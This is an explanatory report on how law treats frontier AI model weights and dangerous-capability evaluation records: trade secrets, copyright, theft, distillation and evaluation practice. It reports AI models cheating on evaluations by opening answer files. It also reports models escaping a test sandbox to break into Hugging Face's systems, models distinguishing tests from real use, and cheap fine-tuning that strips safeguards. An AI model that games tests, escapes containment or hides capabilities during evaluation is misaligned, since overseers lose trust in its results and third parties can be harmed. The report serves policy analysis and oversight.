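# Legal status and protection of frontier AI model weights and dangerous-capability evaluation records

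## What model weights and evaluation records are, and what legal status means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A model's weights are the files that store what it learned in training. Dangerous-capability evaluation records are the data produced by testing whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Both kinds of data are sensitive, and several areas of law apply to them at once: trade secrets and copyright, security duties, export control, state secrecy, and disclosure rules. Some of these laws restrict access to the data, while others require its disclosure. Together they determine a file's legal status, meaning who may hold and copy it, who must protect it, who may demand to see it, and who is legally responsible for a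 breach.

### Weights, and what a holder can do with them

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts billions of them until the model's predictions are good. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell everything a model can do by reading them, so developers have to test it.

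The file lets another party cheaply use a model that was very expensive to train. RAND (2024), a US research institute, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing those weights from scratch would require the data, the computing power and the training methods. Someone who already has the file needs only the model's architecture (the plan of layers into which the numbers fit) and computing power to run the model. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

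Most people use closed-weight models through an app or a programming interface, without ever handling the weights. Each request goes to servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the server. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with weights, data and code. The most important distinction for the law is whether the weights can be downloaded. Anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved, retrain it for any purpose and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

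The holder can also remove the safeguards. A model usually refuses to help with a weapon because of a late stage of training, and a modest amount of further training on harmful examples can undo the refusal. OpenAI reported, however, that its gpt-oss open-weight models stayed below its high capability thresholds even after it deliberately fine-tuned them for harm. Developers have looked for ways to make safeguards harder to remove, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising than adding defences later. Bengio and colleagues cite a tenfold advantage against harmful fine-tuning, though with some loss of useful abilities. Filtering works because the model never learns the material. If a model has a dangerous ability and only a trained refusal prevents its use, lawmakers should assume that a hostile holder will remove the refusal.

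### One evaluation from start to finish

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends on who is using it. Advice that would help a novice a lot adds little to what a state laboratory can already do, and the novice may still lack the materials to act on it.

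A developer begins a test with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. In an invented cybersecurity example, a person with ordinary computing knowledge wants to break into the websites of small firms but cannot find the weak points. The developer can then test whether the AI model removes that obstacle. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment. Developers may instead compare a new model with an older one that they already judged safe, or simulate a large part of an attack from end to end.

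The task in this case is a set of 400 "capture-the-flag" puzzles. Each is a practice website, cut off from the internet, with a worthless secret phrase hidden inside. The model succeeds if it finds the phrase.

The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model tools, let it reason for longer, and switch off its safeguards, since a refusal would not show whether the model can solve the puzzle. They must not tune on the puzzles whose results they will report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed institutes, recommends using a handful of items for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. So the evaluators look closely at four puzzles, tune on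 296 and keep 100 untouched for the final test.

On those 100, the model finds 86 phrases. Each attempt has left a transcript, a full log of the instructions, the model's output, the commands it ran and the replies it got. Reading the transcripts, the evaluators find three attempts in which the model opened a solution file left on the server. They count these as failures, which lowers the score to 83. This kind of cheating is common enough that *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's joint work with its British counterpart on tools to detect it.

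*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives a score of 83 out of 100 a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scored 87 might be no better. Interpreting the score also requires a threshold for concern, so the evaluators set a rule beforehand: below 60% they would treat the capability as absent, and above it they would test further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes sample text with the same threshold for a test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices scored 60%. The rule is deliberately asymmetric because puzzles are easier than real break-ins, so failing them is strong evidence of inability but passing them is weak evidence of danger. In the example, the developer therefore cannot rule out the capability and must run a harder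 test or add safeguards before release.

Real evaluations can go wrong, and their results can depend on what the test measures. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that helped them cheat. CSIS also reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, found that 5.2% of those with AI help completed the workflow, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models in that trial are now old, but the gap between writing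 a protocol and carrying it out is still a good reason to distrust any score reported without its method.

### The parts of an evaluation record

An evaluation record is everything that such a test uses or produces. McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria for what a developer should report, and the international network's guide adds what evaluators should keep. Put together, and with the weaknesses that testers find along the way, they give roughly these parts:

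| Part | What it contains | What an outsider cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The actor, the route to harm, the ability of concern | Whether the test has anything to do with a real danger |
| Tasks and grading | Questions or test environments, answer keys, scoring rules | How hard the test was, and whether it measured the right thing |
| Model and settings | Exact version, safeguards on or off, software used | Which model the result describes |
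| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, extra training, attempts tried and dropped | Whether a low score reflects low ability or low effort |
| Transcripts | Logs of the model's attempts and of any automated grader | Whether the model cheated, refused or misunderstood |
| Scores | Results, margins of error, human or other baselines | How much weight the numbers can bear |
| Weaknesses found | Ways around safeguards, flaws in software or in the test environment | What needs repair |
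| Conclusions | Thresholds, risk judgement, disagreements, release decision | Whether the decision followed from the evidence |

The "model report" or "system card" that a developer publishes at release contains only a small part of the evaluation record. Records also differ a good deal between developers because consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to CAISI's 2026 paper *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A statute that uses the term "evaluation results" without specifying which parts of the record are included could cover anything from one percentage to a complete log of a break-in.

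Elicitation sometimes involves retraining the model, which produces a new set of weights, quite possibly without safeguards. It makes sense to treat that file as weights, wherever the evaluators store it.

### A capability, and knowledge about one

Weights give their holder a capability, while evaluation records give knowledge about one. The value of that knowledge depends heavily on who has it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between weights and the know-how for building models. A stolen weight file is useful immediately, while a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to follow it. Know-how is also harder to contain because a person can remember it or accidentally reveal it in conversation.

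Their subject is the know-how of model-building, so the comparison applies only in part to evaluation records. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards is useless without access to that model or a similar one, but the answer key to a test on weapons can be dangerous to publish even if no AI model exists. Elicitation methods fall somewhere between these two cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that inexpensive prompting and fine-tuning techniques could let small teams get more out of publicly available models. A good elicitation section is largely a list of such techniques, and it comes close to being a capability when combined with an open-weight model.

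Outsiders also use evaluation records as evidence to hold a developer to account, which further distinguishes them from weights. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck, which obscured troubling data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In both cases the firm controlled the evidence about its own product. European rules already rely on AI developers' records for accountability. The law firm BCLP says that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they place a model on the market. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

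Keeping evaluation records secret therefore hinders oversight more than keeping weights secret. A regulator can often judge a developer's conduct without a copy of the weights, but would struggle to do so without the records. Weights have some value as evidence because someone with enough access to the model can repeat a test and check the result, but that person needs the record to know which test to repeat.

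### Five interests that the law may protect

Arguments about "protecting" this data tend to conflate several aims. The most familiar is protecting the owner's investment. For weights, that investment is the cost of training and the lead over competitors. For records, it is smaller and of a different kind. A private set of test questions, for example, loses much of its value once the questions end up in the training data of later models.

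Public safety and national security are different concerns, although they overlap and lawyers and policymakers often treat them as one. Public safety concerns harm to people, whoever causes it. It is threatened by a model without safeguards, and by what ISED calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook" for getting around them. National security also concerns relative power between states. If a rival government obtained a leading model and used it only to strengthen its own industry and army, the first state would lose relative power even if no member of the public were harmed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should keep the most advanced weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, "similar to controls on other sensitive information". This is a proposed strategy, and whether the law treats weights like other sensitive information is a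 separate question.

Model weights and evaluation records can expose personal information. Training data can include details about real people, some of which a model may reproduce, and a trial with human volunteers produces records about them. But open-weight models can also protect privacy, because a hospital that runs one on its own machines does not have to send patients' data to anyone.

The last interest is public knowledge, meaning that scientists, journalists, voters and buyers can find out what these systems can do. Open weights let outsiders study a model directly, and published evaluations let them check a developer's claims. ISED makes openness the default for evaluators, who need a reason to withhold information.

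One document can involve several of these interests. For example, a transcript might show a model, with its safeguards defeated, explaining how to attack a common type of server. The developer would want to keep the transcript private, and so would anyone who runs such a server, at least until a fix exists. A researcher who doubts the developer's safety claims would want to read it. Whose interest should prevail depends partly on who receives which version of the transcript.

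### The four parts of a special legal category

Much of the law that applies to weights and records is general. Trade secret law protects recipes and customer lists on the same terms. The information must have value because it is secret, and the holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A special legal category instead singles out a class of information because of what it is or could do, and attaches extra duties or limits to it. Any such category needs to set out what it covers, what triggers coverage, which duties follow, and how coverage ends. In European privacy law, for example, the category of health data covers information about a person's health. It applies as soon as the information concerns an identifiable person, without any official decision. The law then bans processing the data, with listed exceptions, and coverage ends once nobody can identify the person.

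Defining coverage for weights means deciding whether the category includes only the finished model or also every checkpoint and every derivative model, meaning one that somebody makes from another by further training, compression, merging or training on its outputs. For records, it means deciding which rows of the table above the category includes.

The trigger for giving weights a particular legal status could be the amount of computing power used in training, a government designation, or a result in a dangerous-capability evaluation. An evaluation result fits the purpose best, but if a high score brings costly duties, the developer has a reason to try less hard to elicit dangerous capabilities. The evidence of that would be in the evaluation record, so whoever enforces a rule based on test results would need access to the records.

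Legal duties can include securing the data, limiting who sees it, reporting its loss, or giving it to a regulator. Security and access limits suit weights well enough. But if they applied to evaluation records without a duty to give those records to a regulator, they would shield the developer from scrutiny in the name of safety.

The law should also specify when coverage ends. RAND excludes published models from its security advice because guarding particular copies no longer achieves anything. Weights might also stop being special as other developers catch up, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If an evaluation record describes a way around a safeguard, that information may stop being dangerous once the developer fixes the flaw, but the record can matter in court years later as proof that the developer knew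 about it. The duty to keep such a record confidential and the duty to preserve it therefore need different end dates.

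## How copying and frequent change complicate protection

Legal protection is simplest when a thing stays where its owner left it and remains recognisably the same. If someone steals a painting, the owner notices the loss and can identify the painting, and a court can order its return. Weights and evaluation records are harder to protect. Anyone with access can copy weights quickly, and developers keep replacing them with new versions. Evaluation records are also easy to copy, and they can become less accurate, less dangerous or more dangerous over time even if nobody edits them.

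### Copies that nobody can recall

A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place and the developer's service running, so the only sign of the theft may be an unusual flow of outgoing data. A court can order a known thief to delete the file, but it cannot confirm that no other copy exists, and its order does not reach unidentified people who have copies. Returning the property, the obvious remedy for an ordinary theft, does not help because the developer still has the file.

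Copying weights also takes little time and storage. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that describes the model, its weights use a 4-bit format. The file should therefore take up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), which fits on one ordinary disk. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can move it in about 19 minutes. At 16 bits per weight, a common format in training, the file is four times as large.

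| Format | File size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per weight | 1.4 terabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| 16 bits per weight | 5.6 terabytes | 75 minutes | 5 days |

Real downloads come close to these figures. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud company's guide, puts the file at 1.56 terabytes, because the format includes extra numbers for scaling. Four machines each downloaded a complete copy in about 32 minutes. The last column of the table shows why a developer might limit outgoing traffic. A limit gives the developer a day or more to notice a copy being made, but does not prevent it.

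Developers also make many copies themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that weights in training change constantly and sit on a few tightly controlled clusters, whereas a model in service stays unchanged for long periods in the memory of many rented machines. The developer controls the software on those machines but not the buildings, the cables or the neighbouring customers. The paper proposes scattering the weights across a chip's memory so that an intruder who captures the raw contents cannot easily reassemble them. Its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is modest but probably realistic for a file that has to be in so many places.

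### What a thief still needs

A model of this size needs far more computing power than a laptop has. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's newest B300 chips or at least 16 B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 chips, which the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates would cost more than 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) to buy, in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. A thief could rent chips instead. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. That cost would deter a curious individual but hardly a well-funded criminal group, although renting leaves records with the cloud company.

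Running a copied model also takes know-how. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, reports that one standard program failed to load the model on slightly older chips because of a memory fault, while another worked. This user had software that specialists had already adapted to K3. The vLLM team had to redesign part of its memory management for the model's unusual architecture, and published the result on the day the weights came out. Someone who steals a closed-weight model gets no such help and must write the software or steal that too. A state laboratory could probably do so. If the thief then published both the weights and the software, later users would not have this problem.

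### One model, many files

If a court order or licence covers "the weights" of a model, it may be unclear which files that includes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists 380 checkpoints and 23 compressed builds for six models, including 68 checkpoints for the largest. An early checkpoint may be almost useless, while one from the last days of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. An order that covers only the final file could therefore leave a near-equivalent unprotected, while one that covers every checkpoint would include many files that hardly matter.

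After releasing a model, a developer may find a way around its safeguards and train it a little more to close the gap. This slightly changes many of the weights, so a check for an exact match with the old file fails. Customers still regard the model as the same product, and the developer's investment is the same. But the update doesn't repair existing copies of the old file, so anyone who kept one still has a model with the safety flaw.

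Updates can also make a model more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, is the same size as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A legal threshold based only on the size of a model or of its original training run, such as 10^26 operations, can miss these gains.

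Compression has almost the opposite effect to a safety update. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 changes nearly every number in the file and cuts its size by three quarters, but a well-compressed model behaves much as it did before. Moonshot trained K3 to work with this rounding and intended people to use the 4-bit file, so a compressed file is not always a lesser copy.

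Even slight fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and did not have the weights. The model is long out of date, but the experiment still illustrates a legal problem. Under European guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification is significant, and Gomes argues that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to qualify. A rule based on how much someone changed a model therefore does not cover what is perhaps the most dangerous change.

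Fine-tuning may not produce a new copy of the model. Many developers distribute an adapter, a small file that contains only the adjustments and must be combined with the original weights to work. Others merge two models by averaging their weights, so the result derives from both models and may have two owners.

Whether different versions of a model's weights count as the same legal object depends on why the law protects them. An owner cares whether one file was made from another, which can still be established in principle after checkpoints, updates, compression, fine-tuning and merging, although it can be hard to prove. A safety regulator cares what a file can do, which its origin does not reliably indicate. A small, heavily reduced version of a dangerous model may be harmless, while an unrelated model may be just as dangerous as the original.

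### Distillation

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without copying any weights. Someone sends many questions to a capable model, the teacher, and collects its answers, ideally with the working. They then train a second model, the student, to predict those answers, which adjusts the student's own weights until it responds much as the teacher did. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can do this more efficiently because they can also see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next piece of text. Customers of an online service usually get much less than that, but the student can still learn a good deal from the text alone.

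The student can be far smaller than its teacher and have a different architecture. According to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, most people who ran DeepSeek-R1 at home were using one of the distilled versions that DeepSeek published alongside the full model. These versions had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the full model. A Mac mini could run the 7-billion-parameter version, which is about a hundredth the size of the original.

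Protecting the weights file therefore does not fully protect what makes it valuable. Developers sell access to their models' outputs, and a distiller can use those outputs to train another model. A rule against copying weights does not cover distillation, which may or may not be unlawful on other grounds. Evaluation transcripts are also outputs. If an evaluator stores thousands of transcripts in which a model successfully breaks into computers, the collection is both evidence about that model and training material for another.

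It is uncertain how well distillation transfers the most dangerous abilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American assessment of K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation might explain why K3 is so far behind on such tasks. If so, imitation passes on everyday skills better than rare and difficult ones, and distillation threatens a developer's revenue more than public safety. But this is a guess about how Moonshot trained K3, and one unconfirmed case is not enough to base a law on.

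### A result belongs to one version and one setup

Many legal documents certify a lasting fact about a product, such as the weight a crane can lift. An evaluation score is less stable because it describes a particular version of a model, with particular tools, after a particular effort to elicit its capabilities. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them on HLE-Full, a set of very hard questions, though the weights were the same. Some details matter less. On one programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with a simpler alternative.

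The amount of computing a tester allows can matter even more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on hacking tasks, measures a model's ability by how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave it a budget of 10 million tokens and reran the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Part of the increase may come from giving the model a second try, but an attacker can also try twice.

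Safeguards also make evaluation records harder to interpret. In the joint assessment of K3, the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison does not describe those models as customers normally use them. Moonshot AI had the reverse problem when it tested Claude Fable 5 on a long programming test. The service fell back to a substitute response on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered the score. A court or regulator that sees only a score, without these details, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the developer knew.

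Better methods will not overturn a demonstration that a version of a model can do something dangerous, but a tester with a larger budget or a better prompt may disprove a finding that it cannot, even a month later. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed even at the time of testing.

### How the sensitivity of a record falls and rises

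When a developer fixes a weakness in a closed-weight model, the record of that weakness soon becomes less dangerous. With an open-weight model, the weakness remains in every old copy, and a record of how to exploit it stays useful for as long as people run those copies. The same is true of a record of a flaw that a model found in ordinary software during a test, because a published fix helps only the people who install it.

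Sensitivity also falls when open models catch up, because keeping an ability secret achieves less once anyone can download a model that has it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months. The two studies used different methods, so their figures do not show whether the gap has widened again. They do suggest that much of a closed model's secret hacking ability will be freely available within a year, though the hardest abilities may take longer.

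Comparisons between models can go out of date even faster. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released in June 2026. By late July, K3 had overtaken the previous open leader on the browser test, scoring 32% against 24%, although a single test of 41 tasks has a wide margin of error. The earlier judgement was sound when it was made, but anyone who relied on it in August without checking the date would have been mistaken.

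A record can become more sensitive when somebody finds a better way to use it. A transcript of an attack that failed halfway may look harmless, but the completed steps become useful if a newer model can continue from there or a better prompt gets the old model past the obstacle.

Combining records can have the same effect. AISI published the average progress of several models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and noted that GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11, then stalled. On its own, this helps a reader judge the model and gives an attacker very little. But if a second document described exactly what step 12 involves, and a third named a tool that handles such steps well, someone with all three would know where the model needs human help and which tool to use. Each author could have had good reasons to publish, and no single document would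 be dangerous alone.

Laws and office procedures that classify each document separately, when it is written, deal poorly with documents that become dangerous only in combination, because the official who reviews one may never have seen the others. But treating every fragment as dangerous because of what it might later combine with would justify hiding almost the entire record, including the parts outsiders need to hold a developer to account.

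### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Some people conclude that restricting anything so easy to copy is pointless. Gomes argues more carefully that restrictions by any single country are unlikely to contain open models, because these models spread across borders and are easy to copy. The best-known precedent is the American attempt to control encryption software.

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. For mass-market software the government readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A computer could try all of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in about eight days using spare computing time on other people's machines. Phil Zimmermann had already released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over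 the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into working software. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, after years of pressure from industry and court challenges such as the Bernstein case.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but they left millions of ordinary people with worse protection for years. Netscape, for example, shipped its web browser with strong encryption in the United States and weaker encryption abroad. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weakened keys and that attackers could trick a browser into using them.

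The encryption precedent is a strong warning against trying to restrict weights that are already public, since nobody can recall them and a ban would mostly affect people who obey it. It is much weaker for closed weights. A competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent encryption program from published mathematics, but nobody can write K3's weights from a textbook, and training a rival model is very expensive. PGP also ran on a home computer and fitted in a book, whereas K3 would fill 560 million pages at one character per weight and 5,000 characters per page.

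An evaluation record can resemble PGP more closely than a weight file does. A method for getting past a safeguard may fit on one page, and storing or sharing it takes no special hardware. Once such a method leaks, attempts to suppress it are likely to fail, as they did with PGP. It therefore makes sense to restrict the method before it spreads, and the restriction has to work quickly.

### What a delay is worth

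A restriction can be useful without lasting forever, which is the best reply to the claim of futility. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Making access harder also helps, because a barrier that stops a hundred small criminal groups prevents a lot of harm even if an intelligence agency can get past it.

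Gomes objects that restrictions push people towards unsupervised suppliers. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips out of the United States between October 2024 and May 2025. But smuggling chips is different from copying weights, and the case also shows that evasion costs money and risks arrest. A more serious problem is that the restricting country does not fully control how long the delay lasts. The United States can punish someone who steals an American model, but it could not stop Moonshot from training K3 in China and giving it away.

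The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. If a company keeps a powerful hacking model closed for five months but lets the maintainers of widely used software test their code with it, the maintainers can fix many flaws before an equivalent open model is released. The delay mostly postpones attacks if the maintainers get no access, or if hospitals and small firms take a year to install the fixes.

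## Trade secret, copyright and database rights

Trade secret law, copyright and the EU's database right all let an owner stop other people from using information, but each has its own test. Closed weights easily qualify as trade secrets but may well fail the tests for copyright and the database right. The questions, scores and transcripts in an evaluation record can each qualify for different protection.

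### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, apply nearly the same test, which requires that information be secret, have value because it is secret, and be protected by reasonable steps. Neither law requires an author or originality, so weights can qualify even though nobody wrote them by hand.

Competitors do not know a closed model's weights and would pay a great deal for them. A developer can share the weights with a cloud company without losing secrecy if the contract requires confidentiality. The developer must take reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, but these need not be enough to stop an intelligence agency. A court would judge those steps by looking at who could access the weights, what staff had signed, and whether anyone limited and logged downloads.

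The European directive also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. These could include a compressed or fine-tuned version of a stolen model, if courts accept that a model counts as "goods".

If a thief posts the weights online, the owner can sue the thief and anyone who knew or should have known that the file was stolen. But trade secret protection ends once so many people have copies that the weights are no longer secret. In extraordinary cases, an American judge can order officers to seize property without warning the defendant, which helps if the only copy is on one disk.

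Private test questions and elicitation methods in an evaluation record clearly qualify as trade secrets as long as competitors don't know them. An embarrassing score is a harder case because the American statute requires that the information be valuable to somebody who could profit from its disclosure or use, and a developer may want to hide a score mainly because customers and regulators would react badly. Under the broader definition in the European directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests, so a worse score would give the developer a stronger claim to secrecy.

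### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing trade secrets is also a crime under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Ordinary theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, carries up to 15. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was charged with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

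According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets the department describes do not include any weight files.

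A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the theft counts, although he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

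On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

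That month the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, over Beijing's objections (ABC News, 2026). They include his start-up and an investment firm, MiraclePlus. The sanctions law applies to foreign persons who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). So the government could act against companies outside the court's reach, and it did not need the proof of intent to help China that the espionage charges had required.

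Someone who stole weights would face the same two offences. Prosecutors might find the loss easier to quantify than they did with Google's design documents, and a larger loss could bring a longer sentence. But a year in prison does little to deter a theft worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it does not deter a foreign agent who never enters the United States.

### Whether weights have an author

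Copyright generally requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and the Supreme Court let that position stand in March 2026 by declining to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. The case concerned a picture, but the same reasoning poses a problem for copyright in weights, because engineers choose the architecture, data and training settings but an optimisation program sets the numbers.

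Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* reviews the objections to copyright in model weights under European law. The objection that weights are numbers rather than program text is weak, because compiled software is also a string of numbers that people cannot read. Another objection is that no programmer controls the result, although one could argue that high-level control of the training is enough. The strongest objection in the article is that weights are functional. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an expression dictated by technical function is not original. A defender of copyright could reply that function does not dictate any one set of weights, since many different sets would do the same job, but nobody chose between those sets for creative reasons.

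Developers have a better argument for copyright in model weights under British law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who makes the arrangements necessary for its creation. A developer would fit that description, though it might still have to show that the weights are original.

Whether copyright protects model weights matters most for open-weight models, whose licences often forbid certain uses. If the developer has no copyright, those conditions may bind only the people who agreed to them, and not someone who gets a copy from another user without accepting the licence. Developers assert copyright despite this uncertainty. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to the code-hosting site GitHub. Such notices can work even when the copyright claim is doubtful, because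 few recipients will pay for a lawsuit to contest them.

Evaluation records contain more human authorship than model weights do. People write the threat model, the prompts and the conclusions, and copyright protects their wording. It does not protect the individual scores, which are facts, and it probably does not protect the model's side of a transcript. Copyright also does not protect ideas, so it is a poor tool for containing an information hazard (a risk of harm from true information becoming known). A developer might use it to remove a leaked report from a website, but copyright would not stop anyone from explaining in their own words how to get around the safeguard that the report describes.

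### Whether weights contain other people's works

The recent cases about weights concern a different copyright question, whether the developer's file infringes the rights of the people whose works were used to train the model. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained abroad. Getty Images therefore argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her judgment that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" that they learnt in training. In December the High Court of England and Wales, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered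 the question before and reasonable lawyers might differ on it. Getty then took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Even a win for Getty might affect only open weights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability imported and distributed weights in the UK only for the downloadable version, while the weights for the web version stayed on servers abroad. A developer could therefore avoid this kind of liability by keeping its model closed.

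GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It treated this memorisation as reproduction (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). The exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany (HLC, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

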